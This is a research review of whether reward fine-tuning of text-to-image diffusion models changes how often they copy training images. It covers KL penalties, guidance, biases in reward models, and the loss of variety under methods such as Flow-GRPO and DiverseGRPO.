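Many rewards have an upper limit, unlike a normal distribution. Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, used a counting reward that reaches its maximum of 1 when an image contains the right number of objects. Many different images can get that maximum, and even very strong optimization of the reward cannot favor one over another.

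This limits how much a copy can gain. If half of the reference model's images for a prompt already get the maximum reward, Z(c) is at least half of exp(r_max/β), and no image can become more than twice as probable. Before tuning, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium passed 50% of the Flow-GRPO team's counting tests and 24% of their object placement tests. On a prompt with those success rates, a counting reward could make a copy at most about twice as probable, and a placement reward at most about four times as probable. Reward models trained on human preferences give finer scores with fewer ties, so the second example probably describes them better.

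#### Moving reference models

Some methods periodically replace the reference model with a newer version of the tuned model. Zhu and colleagues warn that the tuned model can then drift far from the original and exploit flaws in the reward, and they limit this drift by adding a second penalty that ties the model to the original. In the formula, each replacement applies the multiplier again. With the numbers from the first example and Δ/β = 2, a copy's share would rise from 5% to 28% after one round and to 74% after a second.

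#### The starting noise

In the formula, the finished image is a single choice. Flow-GRPO instead applies its penalty at every denoising step, and tuning doesn't change how often each starting pattern of noise occurs. Under these conditions, the same derivation gives the formula separately for each starting pattern. If the reference model always produces a copy from one pattern, the ideal tuned model does too, however low the copy's reward.

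#### Incomplete optimization

Training never reaches the ideal distribution exactly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that any other model p falls short of the objective's maximum by exactly β × KL(p ‖ p_tuned). Training on this objective therefore moves p closer to the ideal distribution, but a run may stop well before it gets there. Many runs use no KL penalty and stop early instead. The Flow-GRPO paper reports that stopping early does not have the same effect as a penalty.

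The training signal also depends on what the model currently produces. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* points out that the KL penalty can protect a kind of image only while the model still samples it. Once those images stop appearing, nothing brings them back. A copy that disappears early in tuning may therefore never return, even though the formula still gives it some probability. But new images can disappear in the same way, which would leave a copy with a larger share of the model's output.

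### Copies that sampling can and cannot reinforce

If the reference model gives an image zero probability, the formula gives it zero probability after tuning too. In practice, policy-gradient methods have a stricter limit, because they learn only from the images they sample. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2025), a more recent method that also learns from its own samples, generated 24 images for each prompt in a training round. If each image has a 5% chance of being a copy, a group of 24 has a 71% chance of containing at least one, but that falls to 2.4% if each image's chance is 0.1%.

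The tuning prompts matter for the same reason. Flow-GRPO built its counting and placement prompts from templates, such as "a photo of four giraffes", and its text-rendering prompts all described a sign with certain words on it. Few of these prompts are likely to match the captions of heavily duplicated web images, so most memorized images probably never appear during this kind of tuning.

When a copy does appear, DiffusionNFT uses it much as ordinary training used the original picture, adding noise to the finished image and training the network to remove it. The method pulls the network towards images that scored above their group's average and pushes it away from those that scored below. A high-scoring copy would therefore act rather like another duplicate of the training picture.

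Reward backpropagation does not depend on sampling in the same way, because it follows the gradient of the reward. This can lead to images that the reference model almost never produces. But the gradient contains no information about the training set, so it would lead to a particular training image only by chance or because the network already tends to produce it.

#### Prompts that almost always give a copy

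When nearly every sample for a prompt is the same picture, the samples get nearly the same reward, so a method that compares their rewards has little to learn from. Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved a version of this for text in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). They showed that the average training signal for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of its rewards shrinks, even if the rewards are far from the best possible.

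The same effect appeared in experiments. Three of the seven text datasets contained many prompts with almost no variation in reward, and tuning had little effect on the rewards for those prompts. Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales updates, did not solve the problem because it rescales the update for the whole batch, and the low-variation prompts still contribute almost nothing to it. The proof depends on how language models choose words, so it doesn't directly cover diffusion models. If the same holds for images, tuning would neither strengthen nor remove the copies on fully memorized prompts.

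Flow-GRPO complicates this because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, so rewards of 0.699, 0.700 and 0.701 give the same training signal as rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and says it causes reward hacking, because the model is optimized for tiny and often meaningless differences. On a memorized prompt, the differences would be between almost identical copies, perhaps a slightly brighter colour or a sharper edge. Tuning might then change the picture until it no longer counts as a copy, or it might only change small details.

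*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends leaving out prompts whose images score nearly alike and changing how the method divides by the standard deviation. Either step would reduce the direct effect of tuning on fully memorized prompts. Zheng and colleagues suggest dividing by the standard deviation across all prompts, which would also keep small differences between a prompt's image scores small.

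### Changes that spread to other prompts

The formula handles each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so tuning on one set of prompts can change the images for another. Flow-GRPO tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts about 60 kinds of object, and the model's score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two, three or four objects also got better at drawing five or six, with accuracy rising from 13% to 48%.

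These tests measured whether images matched their prompts, not whether they copied training images. They show that tuning can affect memorized captions that never appear among the tuning prompts. Tuning could make copying less or more likely. It might weaken the link between a caption and its training picture as a side effect of teaching the network to follow prompts more closely. Or it might make the network respond more strongly to every caption, including those that trigger a memorized image.

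The KL penalty gives little protection against increased copying. It is calculated only on images generated from the tuning prompts, so it doesn't directly limit changes on other prompts. The model could copy the training image for a memorized caption much more or less often while the measured KL stays small.

### Tuning without guidance

Guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt during sampling, strongly affects copying, and some reward-tuning methods now drop it. DiffusionNFT starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with guidance switched off. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, the starting model scores 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it. After tuning on this test, the model scored 0.98 without guidance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward tuning can learn what guidance does or substitute for it.

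If the tuned network has learned to imitate guidance, it may copy as often as the guided reference model did, even though guidance is switched off. If the reward has instead taught it to follow prompts in some other way, it may copy only as often as the unguided model. Zheng and colleagues did not look for copies, so we don't know which is closer to the truth.

#### How much copying depends on guidance

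Switching off guidance reduces copying but may not end it. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, analysed the two predictions that guidance combines. At the first denoising step, the prediction without a prompt is close to μ, the average of all the training images. For a memorized prompt, the prediction with the prompt can already be close to the training image x*. Guidance of strength s then gives approximately

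μ + s × (x* − μ),

which exaggerates whatever makes the training image different from the average.

They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 of the captions Webster had found, making 20 images for each. They counted a caption as memorized if any of its 20 images had an SSCD score above 0.7 with the caption's training image, and 135 captions met this criterion. From the first step, the prediction with the prompt was closer to the training image for these captions than for the other 311. Guidance therefore amplifies a copy that the network is already predicting from the prompt.

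Jain and colleagues measured how much changing the guidance can reduce copying, using 500 memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They applied guidance in reverse at the start of generation, pushing the image away from the prompt, then switched to normal guidance. The average SSCD score fell from 0.55 to 0.26, but the 95th percentile fell only from 0.93 to 0.87, so some prompts still produced close copies.

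More guidance does not always increase copying either. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) tested guidance strengths from 0 to 10 in a model that generates 3D shapes. Copying was low without guidance, highest at a strength of 3 and lower again above that. The pattern may differ for images, but it suggests that we can't predict how tuning affects copying just from how strongly the tuned model follows its prompts.

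#### What happens when the weights absorb guidance

Some methods build guidance into the tuned model. Zhu and colleagues sample from their tuned model without guidance, but penalize it during training for differing from the guided reference model. Without a reward, this training would teach the network to reproduce guided images in a single prediction. In the formula, p_ref would then be the guided model, and tuning would start from that model's higher rate of copying.

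Absorbed guidance would also make some defences against copying harder to use. Jain and colleagues prevent copies by delaying guidance, which is impossible when the guidance is part of the weights. Other researchers detect memorized prompts by the unusually large gap between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. If tuning made a network imitate guidance of strength 7.5 exactly, and left its prediction without a prompt unchanged, this gap would become 7.5 times larger for every prompt at a given denoising step. A threshold chosen for the reference model would then flag many prompts that aren't memorized.

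### Copies among stored images

Diffusion-DPO and similar methods train on stored images, so they can teach a model to produce images it would never have sampled on its own. These could include copies that other generators made of their training images, if people preferred those copies.

Training can also make a copy less likely, if people rejected it in favour of a new image. The people choosing see two images and a prompt, and they usually can't tell whether either image is a copy. Whether training on stored preferences makes copies more or less common would therefore depend on how often people happen to prefer them.

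Some methods use stored images without human comparisons. Zheng and colleagues mention DDO, which treats a set of high-quality images as good examples and the model's own samples as bad ones. If the good examples included photographs from the model's original training set, tuning would push the model towards those photographs and away from its own new images. This could increase copying even without a reward model, probably most when the set of images is small and training is long.

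## Do reward models score copies higher than new images?

Reward models probably score copies higher than new images sometimes, but not as a rule. Reward scores fall when researchers stop a model from copying, but the methods they use cause much of that fall. Copies may still have a small advantage on average. A copied professional portrait or film poster could outscore new images generated from the same prompt, while a copied stock photograph with a watermark probably would not.

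This answer is partly inference, because the two closest studies, MemBench and an October 2026 study of how prompts steer generation, report averages that combine copies and new images. A direct test would use prompts that produce copies only some of the time, and score the copies and the new images separately.

### Which rewards learned from real photographs?

A reward model can learn how people compare photographs with generated images only if its training data includes human judgments of both. The table covers the main rewards, including PickScore, two versions of the Human Preference Score (HPS), and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

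| Reward | What people judged | Real photographs included? |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics predictor | The looks of single images | Yes, along with generated images |
| ImageReward | Several images for the same prompt | No |
| PickScore | Two images for the user's own prompt | No |
| HPSv2 | Several images for the same prompt | Yes, about 28,000 |
| HPSv3 | Two images for the same prompt | Yes, about 58,000 attractive ones |
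| Arena reward model | Two images for the user's own prompt | No |
| CLIP | Nothing (it learned from captioned web images) | Yes, but without ratings |

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the aesthetics predictor was trained on ratings of photographs and generated images, and that Stable Diffusion's developers then used it to clean their training data. The predictor that now serves as a reward may therefore have helped select some of the images that Stable Diffusion copies. That alone doesn't give copies an advantage over new images, because the new images come from a model trained on the same selection.

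PickScore comes from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which collected choices through a web app. A user typed a prompt and picked the better of two generated images, and a new image then replaced the rejected one. ImageReward's annotators also saw only generated images and rated each for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking them.

Generated images can still include copies. ImageReward's images came from DiffusionDB, which stores generated images along with their prompts. With DiffusionDB prompts, 1.2% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's outputs closely matched a training image. If that rate also held for ImageReward's roughly 50,000 images, about 600 of them would be close matches, and people would already have ranked them against new images for the same prompts. The true number could be quite different, since ImageReward's images came from other versions of the model.

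HPSv2's photographs came from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. Wu and colleagues had annotators rank some of them against images generated for the same caption. Annotators agreed with one another 90% of the time when comparing a photograph with an image from GLIDE, an older generator, but only 66% of the time when the image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Agreement tends to be low when two sources are of similar quality, so the photographs probably had no large advantage over Stable Diffusion 2.0.

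For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) wanted better photographs to represent the upper limit of quality. They gathered pictures from the internet, kept the 10% with the highest aesthetic scores in each category, and had several generators make competing images from machine-written captions. If annotators usually chose the photographs, HPSv3 would have learned to prefer polished professional pictures, and copies of such pictures could receive higher scores.

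The newest reward in the table uses far more data but no photographs. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of competing generators (*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*).

CLIP might also favour copies because of its training data. The version used in the October 2026 study was trained on LAION-2B, the same collection as Stable Diffusion. If a picture and its caption appeared there many times, CLIP may have learned to score that pair as an especially good match. Clark and colleagues note that PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of an open CLIP model, so they could have inherited this preference. The results from MemBench give this explanation little support.

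### Do scores fall when copying stops?

Hong and colleagues tested four ways to suppress copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the 3,000 memorized prompts in MemBench. Without suppression, 45% of the images had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a memorized image. Every method reduced that share and also lowered the average CLIP and aesthetic scores.

A lower score after copying is suppressed could mean that the rewards prefer copies, or that the suppression methods make the images worse in other ways. One method inserts random words into the prompt, for example, and an image that reflects those words will match the original prompt less well, whether or not the model would otherwise have copied anything. Hong and colleagues also saw distorted images and lost detail after suppression.

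Their results for ordinary COCO captions help separate these explanations. These captions rarely lead to copies, so any loss with them comes almost entirely from the method. The table compares the losses at strong settings, calculated from their published averages.

| Method | Images still above 0.5 | CLIP change, memorized prompts | CLIP change, ordinary prompts | Aesthetic change, memorized prompts | Aesthetic change, ordinary prompts |
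|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six random words | 5.6% | −0.015 | −0.022 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Six random numbers | 5.5% | −0.015 | −0.023 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Rescaled attention to the prompt | 5.0% | −0.019 | −0.017 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Adjusted prompt encoding | 1.5% | −0.009 | 0 | −0.14 | 0 |

With random words and numbers, the match to the prompt fell further on ordinary prompts than on memorized ones, so the method itself can explain the whole loss on memorized prompts. The aesthetic score, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell by 0.05 or 0.06 more on memorized prompts than on ordinary ones. The score could therefore slightly favor copies, but there was no such difference with attention rescaling.

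Adjusting the prompt encoding, a method from Wen and colleagues, is harder to interpret. It changes the encoded prompt to reduce the gap between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. This gap is usually already small for ordinary prompts, so the method probably barely changes them, and tests on them can't measure how much it damages a memorized prompt.

Hong and colleagues also searched the web with the memorized prompts. The images they found looked little like the memorized ones (average SSCD score of 0.088) but matched the prompts better than Stable Diffusion's outputs did (CLIP scores of 0.310 versus 0.273). So other pictures can fit these prompts better than the copies do, although Stable Diffusion may not be able to produce them. The prompts may also put copies at a disadvantage, because Hong and colleagues made many of them by swapping words in prompts that already gave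 copies, and a copy cannot reflect a new word unrelated to the original picture.

#### The same similarity, very different rewards

*Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on a preference reward. The paper introduces a method that spreads the model's attention more evenly over the prompt, then strengthens the words and weakens the padding after them. It compares this method with five others on 500 memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, measuring similarity to the training images, CLIP score and ImageReward score.

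Without suppression, the average SSCD score was 0.54 and the average ImageReward score was −0.01. Three methods brought the SSCD score down to about the same level but had very different effects on the reward:

| Method | SSCD score | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Joo and colleagues, mild setting | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Reversed guidance at the start | 0.24 | −0.66 |

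Methods that removed about the same amount of similarity lowered the reward by between 0.17 and 0.65. If losing the copies caused the lower reward, these losses should have been about equal, so most of the loss under reversed guidance must come from something else. Even the smallest loss doesn't measure the advantage of copies, because strengthening the words of a prompt could raise the reward while other parts of the method lower it.

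Milder suppression made the images less similar to training images but barely lowered their reward. On 340 of the prompts, one variant that averaged the model's attention across the words lowered the SSCD score from 0.55 to 0.36 and the ImageReward score only from 0.06 to 0.04. Stronger settings of the same general approach brought the SSCD score close to 0.2, but the reward then fell well below zero.

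Joo and colleagues also applied their method to ordinary prompts, which gives another check on how much damage the method itself does. In DeepFloyd IF, a different image generator, ImageReward scores fell by 0.293 for 48 prompts associated with template copies and by 0.289 for 16 prompts that produced no template copies. These nearly identical losses suggest that the copies had little or no scoring advantage.

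Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave a less clear result. At full strength, the method lowered the score by about 0.31 on memorized prompts but only 0.13 on 25 ordinary prompts. A detector had wrongly flagged those 25 as memorized, so they were not a random sample. Some of the difference might arise because copies score higher, or memorized prompts might be harder for the method to handle.

Memorized prompts do not start out with unusually high rewards. In the same experiment, their images had an average ImageReward score of −0.11, compared with 0.24 for ordinary prompts. Tuning depends on how a copy scores against other images for the same prompt, so this difference doesn't show whether the reward gap is positive or negative. But it is evidence against the idea that copies score well in general.

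### What else do reward models favour?

Several studies show that rewards depend heavily on qualities unrelated to copying. These can help or hurt a copy, depending on the picture.

#### Attractive faces

Most copies that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered from Stable Diffusion were photographs of recognisable people, so preferences about faces are especially relevant. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were generated, but half were real photographs.

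People tended to rank attractive faces higher, even when the instructions asked about image quality. In a leaderboard the researchers simulated from these choices, more attractive generated faces finished 124 points above less attractive real ones, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. When the real faces were the ones people had rated as more attractive, they led by only about 12 points.

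Reward models were also biased toward attractive faces. When Mannering and colleagues edited faces to vary one feature at a time, attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52), and less strongly with those from ImageReward (0.30). They then tuned two generators, one to HPSv2.1 and one to PickScore, and the faces these produced became more attractive during training.

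A copied celebrity portrait might score well for this reason, especially if a photographer lit and retouched it carefully. But the other images generated for the same prompt show the same celebrity, and some may be more flattering. Tuning could then favour an idealised face over the one in the training photograph.

#### Race and gender

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found that reward scores also depend on a person's apparent race and gender. They raised the reward of individual images by adjusting the starting noise, without retraining the generator. When they used HPS or ImageReward with prompts that did not mention race, more than 80% of the images that originally showed Black people changed so that a classifier labelled them as showing White people.

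If tuning a generator's weights has a similar effect, the generator could copy some people's photographs less often and other people's more often. An average copying rate would not show this. For a person whose photograph the generator has memorized, the change in how often it copies that photograph matters more than the average.

#### Detail that the prompt does not mention

A photograph usually contains many things that its caption leaves out. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP and rewards based on similar networks mark images down for such detail. They approximate the CLIP score as

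score ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) × I(v)).

I(v;t) is the information the image and the text share, I(t) is the information in the text, and I(v) is the information in the image. Detail that the text doesn't mention increases I(v) but not I(v;t), so the score falls. By this argument, a richly detailed copy would tend to score lower than a plain new image when the prompt is short.

Their own test supports this much more for CLIP than for preference rewards. They took preferred images from Pick-a-Pic and made richer competitors, using prompts that a language model had expanded. They treated the richer image as the better one, so random choice would be right 50% of the time. CLIP scored the richer image higher 53% of the time, ImageReward 58%, HPSv2 72%, PickScore 75% and the aesthetics predictor 78%. The last three would therefore often reward the detail in a professional photograph, whether a model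 had copied the photograph or made a new image with similar detail.

#### Images that ignore the prompt

The aesthetics predictor does not take the prompt as input, so it can't penalize a copy for not matching the prompt. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* that it gave high scores to almost identical images whatever the prompt. They had to add a separate check that the requested object was present. Fine-tuning on this reward alone could lead a model to produce the same attractive copy for unrelated prompts.

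Reward models that do use the prompt should score such copies lower, but perhaps not by much. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 people compared generated images on several qualities. Their overall ratings correlated strongly with aesthetic quality but only weakly with whether the requested objects appeared. A reward model trained on similar judgments could still give a beautiful copy a high score when it leaves out something the prompt requested.

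### Which copies might win, and which might lose?

This evidence supports some predictions about which kinds of copy could outscore the other images for their prompts, though they remain untested.

A copy is most likely to score higher than a new image when the prompt names an existing work. If someone asks for the *Mona Lisa*, a faithful reproduction matches the prompt better than a new portrait of a smiling woman, and people would probably choose it. Rewarding a model for following prompts would then also teach it to reproduce the painting. If the prompt is for a variation, such as the *Mona Lisa* as a robot, a new image should score higher.

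**Posters and book covers.** A copied poster has a professional layout, and its lettering may be more legible than a new image's. But a model that has memorized a layout can fail to follow changes to the prompt. Joo and colleagues show Stable Diffusion producing nearly the same book cover after they added "Robot" or "Old" to the prompt. ImageReward or CLIP could give a higher score to a new cover that includes the change.

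There are reasons to expect PickScore, HPSv3 and the aesthetics predictor to favour professional photographs. Ban and colleagues found that tuning to preference rewards made images more photorealistic, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. However, any such preference applies equally to new images that look like professional photographs. As generators improve, more of their new images will meet that standard, so a copy's quality will give it less of an advantage.

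**Product templates.** Ma and colleagues observed that product pictures tend to have low aesthetic scores, so they selected photographs separately within each category. A new image with a more interesting setting could easily outscore a template copy with a stock background. But a prompt for a T-shirt produces product pictures whether or not the model copies, and all of them may score poorly. A template copy can also follow the prompt well in the part that varies, such as the design printed on the shirt. If the reward depends mostly on that design, tuning might improve it and leave the copied person wearing the shirt unchanged.

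**Watermarked stock pictures.** People probably prefer clean images to ones with a company's watermark across them, so a reward model trained on their choices may learn to score watermarked images lower. Fine-tuning with that reward model would then make watermarked copies rarer. But the diffusion model might still copy the photograph and leave out only the watermark, which would raise the score while removing the most visible sign of the picture's source.

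## Does the loss of variety after reward fine-tuning mean more copying?

Losing variety after reward fine-tuning doesn't by itself mean that a model copies more. Reward fine-tuning can cut the measured variety of a generator's images by about half, but in the main experiments, researchers compared a tuned model's images with one another or with the reference model's images, never with the training set. A model can lose variety by repeating an image that isn't in its training data, and a model that copies many different training images can still produce varied output.

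Researchers call this loss of variety diversity collapse, and it affects how often a model copies. If a prompt sometimes produces a copy before fine-tuning, a fully collapsed model will produce that copy almost always or almost never. Collapse also makes copying harder to measure, because extraction attacks use repeated outputs as a sign of memorization, and a collapsed model can repeat images that aren't copies.

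### How much variety do tuned models lose?

Liu and colleagues saw a severe loss of variety when they used their method, Flow-GRPO, to raise the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Without a KL penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The scores rate each image separately, so they did not reveal this loss. The average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.41, and the aesthetic score on a separate set of prompts rose from 5.39 to 6.15. With a penalty of strength 0.01, the images stayed varied and the PickScore was almost as high (23.31), though training took longer. Liu and colleagues showed the difference in variety with sample images but did not measure it.

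Two later experiments did measure variety. For *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues (a different team) generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them using DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgments of how alike two pictures look. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned the generator FLUX.dev on about 37,500 prompts, then made 100 images for each of 85 test prompts. One of their measures used DINO, a general image-recognition network. On both the DreamSim and DINO measures, a higher score means images for the same prompt differ more.

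| Generator and reward | Variety measure | Before tuning | Tuned without a KL penalty | Tuned with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | DreamSim | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | DreamSim | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | DreamSim | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | DreamSim | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
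| FLUX.dev, PickScore | DINO | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The DINO and DreamSim scores use different scales, so they aren't directly comparable. Tan and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. Without a penalty, the DINO-based Vendi score fell from 5.1 to 2.8.

The KL penalty preserved much less variety in these experiments than the Flow-GRPO paper suggests. A likely reason is that both teams used a strength of 0.001, a tenth of the value in the Flow-GRPO experiment. For FLUX.dev, even this weak penalty removed more than half of the improvement in PickScore, while preventing less than half of the loss in the DINO score.

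#### The choice of reward

Some rewards reduce variety faster than others. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to three rewards: PickScore, a vision-language model's check of whether the image matched its caption, and a combination of the two. All three reduced variety, PickScore the fastest and the caption check the slowest.

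A new training method generates two slightly different images from the same starting noise, then moves the model toward the one with the higher reward. It raised rewards much faster than Flow-GRPO did, but models trained with the two methods had lost about the same amount of variety when they reached the same reward. In these tests, the loss therefore depended more on how far the reward had risen than on the training method.

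McAllister and colleagues also tried KL penalties of different strengths. Stronger penalties preserved more variety, but the images matched their prompts less well and scored lower on predicted human preference.

#### What counts as "before tuning"

The measured loss of variety also depends on the baseline. McAllister and colleagues found that guidance alone greatly reduced the variety of the reference model's images. In one comparison, a tuned model without guidance was about as varied as the reference model with guidance. A researcher could therefore report a large loss or almost none, depending on whether they used the reference model without or with guidance.

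Some reference models have already had preference tuning. Tan and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as a model whose developers used direct preference optimization. The figures for that model therefore show only the effect of further tuning, as would a count of copies before and after. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a better starting point because it came out before these methods.

### Why does variety disappear?

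Rewards score one image at a time, so an image earns nothing for being different from the others. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the result as a form of selection. Suppose we sort the possible images for a prompt into kinds, such as portraits from the front and portraits from the side. If wₖ is the share of outputs that belong to kind k, then in their model it changes during training according to

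dwₖ/dt = wₖ × (average reward of kind k − average reward of all outputs).

Kinds of image that score above the overall average become more common. This raises the average, so more kinds fall below it. Eventually only the highest-scoring kind remains, even if its lead is small.

The equation also implies that training for time t multiplies the ratio between the shares of two kinds by exp((r₁ − r₂) × t), where r₁ and r₂ are their average rewards. This has the same form as the formula for the ideal tuned model, with t in place of 1/β, so training longer without a penalty should have much the same effect as weakening the penalty.

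#### Why randomness in each step doesn't help

Researchers who tune language models often try to prevent collapse by rewarding policy entropy, a measure of how random the model's choices are. Tan and colleagues show why this fails for image generators. In the version of denoising they study, each step has the form

next image = μ(current image, prompt) + random noise.

Tuning changes μ, the mean that the network predicts at each denoising step, but a preset schedule fixes the amount of noise added. The policy entropy depends only on the amount of noise, so tuning cannot change it. The network can still learn to move every starting noise pattern towards the same picture.

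When FLUX.dev was fine-tuned with a reward, policy entropy stayed constant while the images became more alike, so anyone monitoring only policy entropy would have missed the collapse. Adding a reward for policy entropy did not help. The DINO score was 0.53 with the added reward and 0.54 without it.

### How do the remedies work?

Tan and colleagues replaced policy entropy with what they call perceptual entropy. At each denoising step, they pass the noisy image through a recognition network and measure how much the random noise changes the network's description of it. They give images extra reward if the noise leads to visible differences.

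A moderate bonus raised the DINO score from 0.54 to 0.66, while PickScore fell only from 0.243 to 0.240. A larger bonus raised the DINO score to 0.78, above the reference model's 0.70, and PickScore was still higher than before tuning. At least by these measures, a model can have both high reward and high variety.

DRIFT, the method from *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, makes three changes to training:

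- It generates twice as many images per prompt as it needs and keeps the half that are most alike. This sounds like a way to lose variety, but in practice it removes images with extreme rewards, which would otherwise cause large changes to the model. In one test, keeping 8 of 16 images gave a DreamSim score of 0.58, compared with 0.47 when training used all 16.
- It adds random noise to the encoded prompt during training, so the model practises on slightly different versions of each prompt. Adding the noise only when generating the test images made no noticeable difference.
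- It rewards each image for differing from the others in its group, up to a limit. Without the limit, bad images could earn a large bonus just for being unusual.

Together, these changes gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a DreamSim score of 0.57 after tuning on PickScore, compared with 0.38 after ordinary tuning and 0.75 originally.

DiverseGRPO also rewards unusual images. It sorts each group into clusters of similar images and gives each image a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of images in the group and n is the number in its cluster. In the paper's example, a rare side view of an elephant appeared during training, and with the bonus, the model kept producing such views later.

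DiverseGRPO also applies the penalty only to the first four denoising steps, which settle the overall structure of the image. The team found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. The usual KL penalty is weakest there because its formula divides by the amount of noise, which is largest at the start, so DiverseGRPO removes this division.

DiverseGRPO raised DreamSim diversity scores by 14% to 19% compared with Flow-GRPO without a penalty, at similar image quality, across two generators and two rewards. The published comparison does not include the untuned generators, so it doesn't show how much of their original variety remained after fine-tuning.

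#### Would the remedies also reduce copying?

None of the three teams counted copies, but the way the remedies work suggests that they could either reduce or increase copying.

If a group of 24 images contained 23 copies of one photograph and one new image, the DiverseGRPO bonus would be 4.9 for the new image and about 1 for each copy. If the group contained 23 similar new images and one copy, the copy would get the larger bonus. The bonus would therefore work against copying on memorized prompts, but could encourage it on prompts that rarely produce a copy.

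DRIFT's selection step could discourage copying or preserve it, depending on how many of the images are copies. The step would usually drop a single copy among many similar new images as an outlier. But if 8 of 16 images are copies of the same picture, the 8 that it keeps as most similar are probably those copies. Training would then compare the copies only with one another, so it could not favor a new image over them, even one with a higher reward.

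A penalty that keeps the early denoising steps close to the reference model's could preserve copies along with variety. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, those steps often determine whether a memorized prompt leads to a copy.

### Why can variety fall without more copying?

All these measures of variety compare generated images with each other, but detecting copying requires comparing them with training images. The table shows invented SSCD scores for two models that each make four pictures of a lighthouse at dusk, with 0.5 as the threshold for a copy.

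| Output | Model A: closest other output | Model A: closest training image | Model B: closest other output | Model B: closest training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Model A now produces only one picture, but that picture is new, so its copying rate is zero. Model B's four pictures look nothing like one another, yet each is a copy of a different training photograph. Model B would score higher on a variety measure. Model A's variety score could be exactly the same if its one picture were a copy of a training photograph.

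#### Collapse onto a random image

Losing variety would not change the average copying rate if the image left for each prompt were chosen at random. Suppose 100 prompts each produce a copy 5% of the time before tuning, and tuning makes each prompt always produce the same image, drawn at random from the reference model's outputs for that prompt. About five prompts would then always produce a copy and the rest never would, so the overall rate would still be about 5%.

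An extraction attack that generated 500 images per prompt would find copies for nearly all 100 prompts before tuning, since each prompt would produce about 25 copies, but for only about five prompts afterwards. The number of recoverable training images would fall by about 95%, even though the share of outputs that are copies stayed the same.

In practice the reward influences which image survives, so the overall rate could rise or fall.

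#### What variety can rule out

High variety in a prompt's outputs rules out frequent copying of any single training image. If a share q of the outputs are copies of the same image, then at least about q² of all pairs of outputs must be nearly identical. For example, if 25% of pairs are nearly identical, at most about half the outputs can be copies of any one image. A model whose outputs for a prompt are all clearly different could still be copying many different training images, as Model B does.

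The published results report average distances, not the share of nearly identical pairs, so we can't use them to calculate this limit. The prompts are also poorly suited to measuring copying. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT used the names of 45 common animals as training prompts, and none of the papers chose test prompts because they were known to produce copies. Copying is concentrated in a small number of prompts, so it could change a lot without affecting these averages.

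#### Comparison with the reference model

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports recall, a measure that comes closer to the question. Recall is the share of the reference model's images that resemble at least one image from the tuned model. After tuning on PickScore without a penalty, it was 0.20 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.07 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The tuned models' samples therefore lacked most of what the reference models had produced.

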